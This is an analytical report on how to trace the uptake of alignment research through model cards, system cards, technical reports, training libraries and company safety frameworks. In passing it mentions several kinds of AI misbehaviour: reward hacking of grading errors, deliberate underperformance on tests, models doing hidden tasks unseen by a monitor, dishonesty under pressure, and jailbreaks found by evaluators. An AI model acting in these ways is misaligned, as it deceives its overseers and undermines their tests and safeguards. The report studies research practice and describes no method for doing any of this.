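The first row comes from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025). The median model card in that paper's data has about 238 words, which leaves little room to explain how a developer trained the model, let alone where the ideas came from.

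The second row comes from *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025). The 14 per cent is far below the 75 per cent found among popular models in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Part of the gap must be real, since the most downloaded models mostly come from companies with staff to write documentation. But the studies also measured different things. Chae and colleagues searched for keywords, and a card can contain a security-related word without describing any safety work.

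Among those 500 models, the amount of safety content depended mainly on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google contained more of the keywords, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained fewer. The number of downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. A paper that Meta's engineers used is therefore more likely to leave evidence of its use in a model card than one that Alibaba's engineers used, just as some firms' legal departments cite more prior art than others.

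Chae and colleagues also found that cards rarely disclose in a standard form where a model's safe behaviour came from, such as training on another model's answers or on feedback from an AI system. Someone tracing alignment research would want this information.

Starting from the papers works even less well. Lu and colleagues took 2,214 papers about compact or adapted language models and searched Hugging Face for matching repositories. About 10 per cent of the papers contained a Hugging Face link, but only 5.6 per cent could be matched to a model's repository. Some of the other links may have led to an organisation's page, an example or a tool. These papers were about particular models, so they should be the easiest to match. An alignment paper that introduces an idea without releasing a model can't be matched this way, because it has no repository of its own.

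### One decision, thousands of links

Uploaders often copy text from existing cards. Rao and colleagues found a discussion of risks in roughly 64,000 cards, and 96 per cent of these had exactly the same text on risks as one of an original set of 2,672 cards. That is an average of about 24 cards for each distinct text. If one of those texts cites a safety paper, each copy adds a link, so one person's decision to cite the paper could produce thousands of links if the text is widely copied.

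Much of this copying happens because developers build on each other's models. They may fine-tune a model (train it further for some purpose) or quantize it (store its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware). Laufer and colleagues used the tags that name a model's "base model" to draw family trees. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, included the original and 146 models derived from it over five generations. If IBM's card cited a safety paper and every derived model's card copied the citation, the paper would have 147 links.

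An analyst can correct for this by leaving out any paper on a model's card that the card of a parent or earlier ancestor already cites. Suppose a base model's card cites a paper on refusals, and the developers of 80 derived models copy the card. Two of these developers, working separately, add a paper on honesty. Thirty of the other derived models are built on one of those two developers' models, and their cards copy the honesty reference too. The raw count is 81 links for the refusal paper and 32 for the honesty paper. The corrected count is one for the refusal paper and two for the honesty paper, which ranks higher because two developers chose to cite it.

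This method requires knowing each model's parents, and the records are often incomplete. Only 53.5 per cent of the repositories that Lu and colleagues studied named the model they came from. When one of the researchers checked 200 papers about such models, 28 per cent clearly identified a single main source, but 79 per cent gave enough information to place the model in a broad family. Where the exact parent is unknown, an analyst can get a more cautious, lower figure by counting each paper once per family. In the example, this would reduce the honesty paper's count from two to one. Comparing the wording of cards can also catch copies that have no base model tag. For models that merge two or more others, the analyst has to check the cards of all the parents.

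Counting first appearances is the right way to measure how many developers decided to use a paper. A funder might instead want to know how many models carry the effects of a method. That count should include the whole model family, perhaps weighted by downloads, because a derived model can inherit the effects from its parent even if nobody copied the parent's card. But further training can weaken or remove a model's safety training, so a derived model may not keep those effects.

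### Sorting the references in a system card

The analyst can read each reference in a system card in context and record how the developer used the paper. Three roles cover most cases: a method used in training, a test run on the model, and background. The developer's own papers can have any of these roles, so it is better to record authorship in a separate column than to add "own work" as a fourth role. Copying out the sentence that contains the reference also lets a second person check the coding.

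OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is a convenient example because it ends with a numbered list of only 13 references. Four concern AI safety. One of these describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to look for ways to make a model misbehave. The other three concern chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which developers can monitor for signs of bad intentions. The table sorts all 13 references by role and author.

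| Role in the card | At least one OpenAI author | Outside authors only |
|---|---|---|
| Method used in training | GPT-Red | None |
| Test, or material for a test | HealthBench, HealthBench Professional, one paper on measuring how well chain of thought can be monitored, one on whether models can control it | GPQA, MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, LAB-Bench |
| Background | Two posts about health products, one joint paper with other organisations on monitoring chain of thought | None |
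| Total | 8 | 5 |

GPT-Red could go in two rows, because OpenAI used it both to train the model to resist attacks and to test whether the training worked. Coding each mention separately, instead of each reference, would count both uses.

All five works by outsiders test what a model can do. GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam contain hard academic questions, MMLU covers general knowledge, the Berkeley leaderboard tests whether a model can use software tools, and LAB-Bench tests skills needed for biology research. None was designed to test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The first four come directly after the paper on controlling chain of thought in the reference list, which seems to follow the order of the text, so OpenAI probably drew on their questions to build that paper's test. If so, even these four references are weak evidence of how OpenAI used the papers' main ideas.

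The list contains no alignment paper written entirely outside OpenAI. The closest is the joint paper on monitoring chain of thought, which argues that developers should try to preserve this way of overseeing models. OpenAI likewise writes in the card that preserving it is a core goal of its research. But OpenAI researchers helped write the paper, so the company may have already held this view.

### What the reference list leaves out

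A company can reuse much of its reference list from one card to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) has 13 references, as does the company's Astra card, and 11 appear in both, including all five by outsiders. Three of the entries are web pages listed as last accessed on 10 December 2025, seven months before OpenAI published the card, so OpenAI seems to have copied them from an earlier document. Adding up references across a company's cards would count such copies as new evidence, so counting each paper once per company is safer. The two lists together contain 15 different works.

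The reference list also omits much of the outside work that went into the card. The GPT-5.6 card has separate sections on evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and by Apollo Research, a safety organisation that checked whether the model would deliberately do badly on tests. Four private companies searched for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. OpenAI also used CyberGym and ExploitBench, two tests of hacking ability. None of these appears among the 13 references. An analyst who collects only the numbered entries will miss them, much as one who collects only the front pages of patents will miss citations in the text.

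Some of this unreferenced work had a clearer effect than anything on the list. The institute found jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours, and OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and block the specific ones the institute reported. Changing a product in response to outside findings is much closer to dependence than most citations are, but in this case there is no paper to link to. If an evaluator used a method it had already published, one could record a link to that paper, but it should be marked as indirect because the developer may have read only the evaluator's report.

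Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no reference list at the end, so the analyst has to search the text for links and the names of tests. Its section headings are a good place to start. In the parts on cybersecurity, bias and alignment, eight headings name a particular test or a piece of software that served as a target. Three of these tests come from published papers and bear directly on how a model behaves:

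- The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information.
- MASK checks whether a model will state something it believes to be false when put under pressure.
- SHADE-Arena checks whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing.

Reported scores are much better evidence of use than an ordinary citation, because the developer must have run some version of the test. They don't show whether the test affected the developer's decisions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, the kind of problem MASK was designed to reveal, but released the model anyway. The result may influence how Anthropic trains its next model, but this card could not show that.

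The three tests also show why it can be hard to say who counts as an outsider. Researchers from Anthropic and other organisations wrote the SHADE-Arena paper. Academics at New York University created the bias benchmark, and one of them, Samuel Bowman, later joined Anthropic. The simplest rule is to record where the authors worked when they published the paper. The same reasoning supports assigning a patent to its original applicant instead of its current owner.

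### Who writes the references, and why

On Hugging Face, the person who uploads a model decides what to cite, and often just keeps the citations from a card they copied. Laufer and colleagues found that cards become shorter from one generation of models to the next and rely more on templates and automatic text. For example, TRL, a Hugging Face program for training language models, can generate a card that names the training method and cites the paper that introduced it. Such a citation is good evidence that the uploader used the method, though it doesn't show that they read the paper.

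The company selling a model writes its system card, and publicity is one of several reasons behind how it chooses its citations. Customers can compare models only if developers name the tests they used, and Anthropic mentions in its summary that its new models set records on several benchmarks made by others. This can lead a company to cite a competitor, as when Anthropic's card reports results on HealthBench, which OpenAI created. Such links are more informative than a company's citations of itself, since Anthropic has little reason to advertise OpenAI's research.

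Companies also tend to cite their own work. Of the 15 works in the two OpenAI lists, ten have at least one OpenAI author. Some self-citation is natural, because a company's researchers study problems in its models and the company then uses the results. But a funder of outside research should count these links separately, as with OpenAI's moderation service.

Regulation is a newer influence. Anthropic's framework for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes inviting outside evaluators to test its models. Both sets of rules concern risk assessment, so they give developers much more reason to describe tests and testers than to name the paper behind a training method. Chae and colleagues note that the European and Californian rules apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computation,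 which leaves out nearly everything on Hugging Face.

Patent examiners add references that applicants leave out. Nobody does this for model cards or system cards, but people whose work was left out can complain. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic updated it to note that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had contributed to one of the biology evaluations. Presumably someone had noticed the omission. An evaluator that works directly with the company can easily ask for credit, but a researcher whose paper an engineer read two years earlier will probably never know that it was used.

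Outside organisations also review the cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and assesses how transparent and verifiable they are. Reviews like this may push developers to document their tests better, but they can't easily reveal a source that a card leaves out, because reviewers see only the published document.

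Developers can also revise a card long after its release. OpenAI changed the Astra card on three dates in September 2026, correcting some health scores, rewriting parts of the alignment section and adding appendices on other products. An analyst should save a dated copy of each version, because later readers may not otherwise be able to find the passage that a link depends on.

### Tests leave more traces than training methods

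Of the 15 works in the two OpenAI lists, ten are tests or supply material for tests, four are background, and only GPT-Red is a training method. Neither list includes a paper on learning from human feedback, even though OpenAI helped develop that method and used it to train ChatGPT. The lists also include no papers on alignment theory.

Anthropic's card has the same imbalance, so the pattern is not limited to one company. Eight of its headings name a test or a target, and none names a training method. Its section on training data and process takes up less than one of about 210 pages and mentions no research paper. The corresponding section in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card fills about half a page out of 80 and has no references. Anthropic does report at some length on problems that it found in its training data, such as models that had learned to exploit errors in the grading, but without identifying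 whose training methods it used.

System cards are meant to report tests, so they may mention evaluation research more often than training research even if developers don't use it more. A company also gains from naming a well-known test, but may lose an advantage by revealing how it trains its models. Open model cards may mention training research more often where a program like TRL fills in the training method.

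Suppose a foundation funds two projects, and one produces a test of honesty while the other produces a method for training models to be more honest. Five developers adopt the test, and all five report their scores in system cards. Five also adopt the training method, but only one mentions it. Judged by system cards, the test would appear five times as influential. The foundation could reasonably use the cards to compare tests with each other, provided it counted developers rather than documents, but it would need another record to assess the training method.

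Theoretical papers are even harder to trace. If a paper first explained why a model might hide its intentions, and other researchers then designed a test for this, a developer would cite only the test. Clinical guidelines omit basic research for much the same reason. As with guidelines, an analyst can find some of the missing papers by following references, here starting from the paper that introduced the test. Papers found this way belong in a separate count, since the developer may know nothing about the theory behind the test it ran.

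## Linking alignment papers to training pipelines and published lab practices

System cards contain little about training, but some developers also publish technical reports on how they built their models. Analysts can use these reports to trace a training method from the paper that introduced it to the models that use it. Code and published policies provide some evidence about developers who publish no such report.

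### Finding the method in a technical report

The relevant passage is usually in a section on "post-training", "fine-tuning" or "alignment", which covers training after the model has learned to predict text. In the clearest cases, one sentence gives the model, the method and the data. For example, Mistral wrote that it had trained the Instruct version of its Mixtral model with direct preference optimization (DPO) on a dataset of paired feedback.

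References elsewhere in a report are weaker evidence. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its related work section cites dozens of papers, including many on other ways to make a model less harmful. According to its methods section, the overall procedure follows two earlier papers, from 2019 and 2020. Those two belong in the dataset as methods in use, and most of the rest are background.

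The analyst also has to decide how far back to start counting. The two papers build on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to make it work on much harder tasks. Counting from 2012 instead of 2017 would double the measured time the method took to reach a product. A reasonable rule is to start with the paper that later developers treat as the origin, here the 2017 one, and to note its predecessors.

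### Three methods and the models that used them

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which output they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model so that its outputs get higher scores from the reward model.

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people watch pairs of clips one or two seconds long and pick the better one. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January 2022. AIwire (2022) quotes OpenAI as crediting "techniques developed through our alignment research", and InfoQ (2022) reports that OpenAI called this the first application of alignment. A developer's own account of where a technique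 came from is better evidence than a citation alone, although OpenAI was crediting its own research.

Even in this well-documented case, the date is uncertain. The paper came out with the announcement on 27 January, but catalogues list the preprint from March, so a program that relied on them would date the paper about five weeks late. More importantly, the models OpenAI sold may not have used the paper's method. OpenAI later listed two of the early ones, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, as trained on human demonstrations and on model answers that raters had scored highest, without reinforcement learning. It listed only text-davinci-003, released in November 2022, as using reinforcement learning with a reward model.

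DPO uses the same kind of comparisons as RLHF but needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly to make preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely.

Researchers at Stanford University introduced DPO in May 2023, so it is the best of the three examples of outside research reaching companies. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys the public documents on six lines of models from five companies. Its quotations from them show that Alibaba used DPO for Qwen 2, and it also reports that Meta used DPO for Llama 3 and Mistral used it for Mixtral.

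In Constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, and the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers to produce training examples. The model then judges pairs of answers against the principles, and reinforcement learning uses these judgements instead of human ones.

Anthropic published the Constitutional AI paper in December 2022 and released the first Claude in March 2023. The link between the two is partly inferred, because Anthropic published no separate documentation for that model and Chalkidis uses the company's earlier papers instead. Claude 2 followed that July, and Anthropic credits the method in its report on that model.

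| Source paper | Model that used the method | Lag | Did the developer's own researchers help write the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, June 2017 | InstructGPT, January 2022 | 4 years 7 months | Yes |
| | text-davinci-003, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months | Yes |
| | Llama 2, July 2023 | 6 years 1 month | No |
| DPO, May 2023 | Mixtral Instruct, December 2023 | 7 months | No |
| | Qwen 2, June 2024 | 13 months | No |
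| | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 14 months | No |
| Constitutional AI, December 2022 | Claude 1, March 2023 | 3 months | Yes |
| | Claude 2, July 2023 | 7 months | Yes |

These lags don't show that DPO was a better idea than RLHF. In 2017 nobody was selling a chatbot that could have used human feedback in this way. By 2023 companies were already collecting comparisons for RLHF and could try DPO on the same data. Constitutional AI had a short lag because Anthropic was developing the method and the product at the same time. All the lags slightly overstate the time to adoption, since a developer chooses its methods before it releases the model.

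Reports can also show that a developer used data released with a paper. This is a stronger link than a citation, because an engineer can cite a paper without reading it, but it is hard to train on a rival's dataset without knowing what it is for. Meta, for example, trained Llama 2's reward models partly on comparisons published by OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had used to get started while it collected its own.

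### Checking a ready-made table

Surveys of AI training sometimes include tables of who uses which method. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) lists about 40 models with their developers and algorithms, and lists DPO for roughly a quarter of them. Of a few rows compared with the InstructGPT paper and the passages that Chalkidis quotes, only some match.

| Row in the survey's table | What the developer's documents show | Result |
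|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters: RLHF | InstructGPT had these sizes and used this method | Correct |
| Meta, 8, 70 and 405 billion: DPO | Llama 3 used DPO, but Meta also trained a reward model | Correct but incomplete |
| Alibaba, 0.5 to 72 billion: DPO | Qwen 2 used DPO in two stages, the second with a reward model | Correct but incomplete |
| Anthropic: AI feedback only | Anthropic also described training on human preferences for several Claude models | Misleading |
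| "Grok-3": DPO | Grok-3 is a model, and its developer is xAI | Unreliable |

The table is therefore more useful as a list of leads than as data. An analyst who copied it would record that Anthropic doesn't use human feedback, although Anthropic states in its documents that it does.

The release dates in the survey by Chalkidis also need checking. It dates Qwen 2.5 eight months before its predecessor, Qwen 2, and puts GPT-4 in November 2023, although OpenAI released it in March 2023. Errors of this size matter little in a survey of what companies disclose, but they could double a lag of seven months or reduce it to zero.

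### Developers disclose less than they used to

Chalkidis asked ten questions about each line of models, such as who chose its objectives, how many comparisons the company collected and how it used them, and graded the answers from 0 to 4. Only the early documents on GPT, Claude and Llama contained high-quality information, and later ones contained much less.

OpenAI's disclosures about its use of human feedback have become less detailed. For InstructGPT, it reported that 40 contractors had labelled the data, and it described their backgrounds and published their instructions. For GPT-4, it gave a brief description and referred readers to the earlier work. For GPT-5, it wrote that it had trained the models to follow its safety policies, but didn't explain whether or how it had used human comparisons. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 is no clearer on this point.

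Secrecy is one possible reason, but Chalkidis puts more weight on others. Developers have shifted their attention to reasoning and to models that use tools, they may have little new to report about human feedback, and they increasingly train on text written by other models. The second reason creates a problem for counting links, because a method can become so standard that developers stop naming it, much as patents that mention polyester don't cite the chemist who first made it. The number of reports that name RLHF could then fall even if every developer still used it.

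By 2026, much of the clearest evidence about training methods comes from research outside the companies' flagship products. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a paper from August 2026, examines 1,601 methods that AI agents proposed while trying to fix known problems in other models. Of the proposals for making models less inclined to seek power, 95 per cent used preference optimization, the family of methods that includes DPO, and most of these used DPO itself. Of the proposals for stopping models from flattering their users, 98 per cent trained the model on its own unflattering answers, building on a 2023 paper. The 2026 paper attributes this convergence to the dominant literature on each problem.

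AI systems now read alignment papers too, and can try out a published method within a single experiment. But the 1,601 proposals represent far fewer independent decisions, because the agents pursued a few problems over many rounds and kept returning to the same papers. The proposals were also experiments, and one that worked did not necessarily end up in a product.

### When a developer changes the method

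Developers seldom use a method exactly as published. To decide whether a modified version still counts, it helps to know what the original does. DPO trains a model to minimise this quantity, known as the loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [g(preferred) − g(rejected)])

Here g is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model has become to give an answer since training began, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly changes in g affect the loss. At the start, g is 0 for both answers and the loss is 0.693. If training makes the preferred answer twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.626 when β is 0.1.

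SimPO, a variant of DPO, drops the comparison with the model as it was at the start of training. It also divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length, so that long answers have no built-in advantage or disadvantage. A developer who uses SimPO has therefore adopted DPO's main idea but not its formula. For Qwen 2, Alibaba kept DPO's formula but used a reward model in the second stage to pick the best and worst of several answers, even though a main attraction of DPO was that it made a reward model unnecessary.

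An analyst can record whether a developer used a paper's method as published, modified it, or took only the general idea, so that counts can include or exclude the looser cases. For Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), counting every method that learns from comparisons would overstate the paper's influence, and counting only uses of the exact formula would miss most of it.

Variants also raise the question of which paper deserves the credit. Li (2026) trained a small model with each of 20 versions of DPO, including the original, and tested the results on school mathematics problems in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*. None was significantly better than the original, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 percentage points. If a developer replaces DPO with one of these variants, most of the credit probably still belongs to the original paper. But the study tested only one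 kind of task at this model size, and when Li repeated part of it with a model nearly five times as large, SimPO came first.

### When the purpose is capability

Methods from alignment research can also make a model more useful without making it safer. Li's experiment, for example, used preference methods to improve a model's score in mathematics. Developers use the word "alignment" loosely. Mistral's report on its Magistral model limits alignment to problems whose answers a program can check. Alibaba wrote that training on preferences made Qwen 2 "helpful, honest, and harmless", but for Qwen 3 it described the aim as improving helpfulness, engagement and style.

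The data and the stated objective are better guides than the method's name to whether a link is about safety. Comparisons of how a model handles dangerous requests suggest a safety purpose, while comparisons of solutions to equations suggest a capability purpose. Many datasets mix the two, so the options for classifying a link must include "both".

InstructGPT belongs in that category. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. On tasks that required answers based only on the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs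 than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias. A funder who wanted to reduce bias could therefore count InstructGPT as a use of the research it had paid for, but not as evidence that the research had achieved its aim.

### When the developer names no method

If a company doesn't disclose its training method, the analyst should record the method as unknown. Recording it as "not used" would make secretive companies look as if they ignored research, and adoption would appear to fall as companies' reports became shorter.

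When a lab doesn't publish its full training method, other researchers can sometimes fill part of the gap by rebuilding the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek named the reinforcement learning algorithm behind its reasoning model R1 and described its rule-based rewards, but did not release the training data or many of the settings. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reviews the many attempts to reproduce R1, some of which reached comparable performance with similar training and open data. These replications show that the published part of the method can work, but not whether DeepSeek did the unpublished parts the same way or which papers its engineers had read. They are better evidence of which research the replicators used, because the replicators published their data and methods.

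Another option is to ask the engineers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies try to develop AI responsibly, 106 of which used interviews. The studies found that companies were adopting toolkits and guidelines more widely, but that staff often lacked training and found the tools poorly suited to their own work, a mismatch that a policy document would be unlikely to reveal.

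These studies cover responsible AI in general, so an alignment version would have to ask about particular papers. As a placebo, like the one in Jaffe and colleagues' patent survey, it could include a few papers that the company had probably never used. Confidentiality and coverage would be obstacles. A company that won't name its methods in a report may not let its staff name them in an interview. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants in Asia, so this kind of research has largely missed the people who build Chinese models.

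### Training libraries

Code is a more open record than most technical reports. TRL, the Hugging Face library that can generate model cards, implements many published training methods. *AlignTune* (Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that runs on top of either TRL or a similar library, Unsloth, and lets users switch between them. A method can therefore pass from a paper to TRL, then to AlignTune, and then to a model whose developer has never seen the paper.

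If a library includes a method, a programmer understood the paper well enough to implement it and thought someone might want it, but that doesn't show that anyone has trained a model with it. The library that Li released contains 51 training algorithms, and adding another requires writing only its loss function, so inclusion in it shouldn't be counted as adoption.

Model cards that TRL has generated and training scripts that select a particular method provide better evidence because they are closer to actual use. But these records cover only developers who work in public. OpenAI and Anthropic may run the same algorithms in private code, which a search of public repositories would not find.

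### Safety tests that people can run

Code also affects which research gets used. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied 31 papers that introduced safety tests for language models. The tests covered jailbreaks, false statements and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read). Two researchers tried to run each paper's code, with a four-hour limit for setting it up and fixing it.

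They report that 39 per cent of the repositories ran without modification and 16 per cent had flawless installation guides. These seem to be shares of all 31 papers, because only 27 papers had a repository and no whole number out of 27 comes to 39 per cent. Twelve working repositories would be 39 per cent of the papers and 44 per cent of those with code.

Tests with code that ran immediately had significantly more citations for their age (p = 0.004). Tests with code that needed repairs had no such advantage, and neither did tests with better-written code. Tests by prominent authors also had more citations.

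Working code plausibly leads people to use a test, but popularity might also lead to working code, because a test with many users gets more bug reports and its authors have more reason to fix the bugs. The study also measured citations from other papers, which can include papers whose authors never ran the test. Citations would also miss a developer who runs a test before every release without publishing a paper that cites it.

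Broken code can also make scores from different system cards hard to compare. If two developers each have to repair a paper's test before they can run it, they may repair it differently and end up running slightly different tests, even though both have used the paper. Chu and colleagues give the example of tests that stopped working when OpenAI changed its Python library, because they didn't specify which version of the library to use.

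### Documents that name their sources

Some developers publish a behaviour specification, which describes how they want a model to act. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is a useful record because Anthropic named its sources. According to a comparison by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, the version published in May 2023 had 58 principles. They drew on the UN's Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service, Anthropic's own research and DeepMind's rules for its chatbot Sparrow.

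The Sparrow rules are the interesting part for a dataset of research links because they came from a rival's research, and Anthropic said what it had used them for without being obliged to mention them. This is about as strong as such evidence gets, although it is still unclear how much any one principle changed Claude's behaviour. Anthropic also trained its models in several other ways, and the published principles were not necessarily the ones it used in later models.

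OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, is much longer, at about 28,000 words. OpenAI uses it to guide the people who rate answers, and has trained some models to reason about it before they respond. This training resembles Constitutional AI, which also trains a model on written principles. But the resemblance doesn't show that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, just as a patent abstract that resembles a paper's doesn't show that the inventor read the paper.

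OpenAI's blog post *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) provides firmer evidence of that connection, though for a different project. It describes how experts write a content policy and label a few examples, which GPT-4 then labels without seeing their answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning and clarify the policy. The post mentions Constitutional AI twice. OpenAI first distinguishes its approach from Constitutional AI, which it says relies mainly on the model's own judgement of what is safe. It then describes an extension "inspired by Constitutional AI", still being tested, that would use models to look for unfamiliar kinds of harmful content.

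An automated search for the method's name would find two mentions and might count both as uses, but one is a contrast and the other describes an experiment inspired by a rival's paper. The experiment is evidence that the paper influenced OpenAI's research, not that it changed the moderation system OpenAI was recommending to customers.

### Safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are harder to connect to papers because companies adopt an approach to managing risk rather than a named algorithm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the three detailed frameworks that existed in August of that year, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By December 2025, when METR published a report with the same title, twelve companies had a framework. Much of the growth probably came from a summit in Seoul in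 May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to write such policies.

| Element of the framework | Companies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 |
| A plan to update the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
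| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

An analyst learns the least from the elements that all twelve companies include. Nearly any corporate policy provides for oversight and updates, so a company could add them without reading any AI research. The last row is more informative because the worry that a test might underestimate what a model can do comes from people who study such tests. A company that addresses this worry probably learned of it from them, directly or indirectly.

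METR traces the approach to its own 2023 proposal, which a company first put into practice that September. METR is therefore counting the adopters of an idea it says it originated. The count is easy to verify because METR quotes the relevant passage from each policy, but its account of the origin is worth checking independently.

Frameworks also change quickly. The December comparison quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to June, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or withdrawn their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model becomes too dangerous. All four are among the eight companies that, according to METR, set conditions for halting development. A dataset built from the December table would include promises that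 no longer hold in the same form.

A published framework is also a statement of what a company intends to do. The index's reviewers complain that the frameworks sometimes lack independent audits and don't make clear who has the authority to stop a release. To show that a framework changed practice, an analyst would need a case where a test result led a company to delay a model or add a safeguard.

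### What shared wording shows

Similar passages appear in many of these policies and may have a common source. That source might be a research paper, another company's policy, a law, or an adviser who helped several companies. An adviser is plausible because METR has written example frameworks and offers to help developers with their own.

The phrase "helpful, honest and harmless" comes from a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. Ouyang and colleagues say in the InstructGPT paper that they are using the language of Askell's paper, so the link is certain. Askell was also a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, having worked on it at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, so the phrase may have reached it through her as much as through the 2021 paper. Alibaba's use of the same three words for Qwen 2 very likely goes back to Askell's paper too, but Alibaba could have taken them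 from any of the many documents that had repeated them by 2024.

Safety frameworks offer less certain examples. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", Anthropic has "Capability Thresholds", and Amazon, which published its framework later, has "Critical Capability Thresholds". Amazon may have combined the other two terms, but the words are common enough that it could have chosen them independently. Unusual details are better evidence. One Anthropic threshold is whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons of mass destruction. Microsoft has a similar threshold and also gives an education in science and technology as its example. The analyst would need earlier versions of both policies to see which company included the detail first, and even then both companies could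 have got it from the same adviser.

| Possible source | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A research paper | An unusual term or detail that appeared first in the paper, ideally with a citation |
| Another company's policy | Unusual wording that appeared first in that policy and is missing from papers and laws |
| A law or official code | A clause that companies added after the rule became public, and that companies outside its reach lack |
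| An adviser or template | Wording that matches the template, in companies known to have used it |

Dates can rule out some of these explanations. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the European Union's code of practice asks for something similar. Both date from 2025, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such thresholds in August 2024. They can't have taken the idea from either text, and the lawmakers may well have taken it from the companies.

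The law is a much more likely explanation for newer passages. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. If five companies add the same clause within a few months of a deadline, and the clause matches a requirement in the law, that is evidence of one decision by a legislature. A paper might still have influenced that decision, but an analyst would look for that link in the drafters' records.

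## Checking an alignment dataset and turning links into estimates

Searching patents, model cards, system cards, technical reports and safety frameworks produces a list of links, but some of them are false and an unknown number of real uses are missing. To estimate how much alignment research AI developers use, an analyst also needs a fixed set of papers, consistent rules for recording a use, and a measure of both kinds of error.

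### Choose the papers first

The analyst should choose the papers before looking for uses of them. If they start from the references in system cards, every paper in the dataset will have a link, so the dataset can't show what share of alignment papers developers use. They may also be tempted to stretch the definition of alignment to include a paper they know a company has used.

Several existing lists could serve as a starting point. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on developing AI safely from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It includes papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author worked at one of the three. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank for which the report was written, gives the total as 61 on its web page. That figure seems to come from an earlier version,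 in which a coding error had excluded relevant papers. If so, the earlier version missed about a quarter of them, so the list of papers needs checking as much as the links do.

*List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* is based partly on the IAPS list, but focuses more on existential risks and adds research that companies released in other forms. It mostly leaves out collaborations with outside researchers, an omission its compiler calls "pretty bad".

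Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) searched more widely for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI with an author at one of five companies or six American universities, and selected those that contained a word such as "safety", "bias" or "alignment". From these, they kept the 1,178 that a language model judged to be about safety or reliability. Their main catalogue, OpenAlex, had no papers from Anthropic, one of the most active companies in the field, so they collected those from the company's website.

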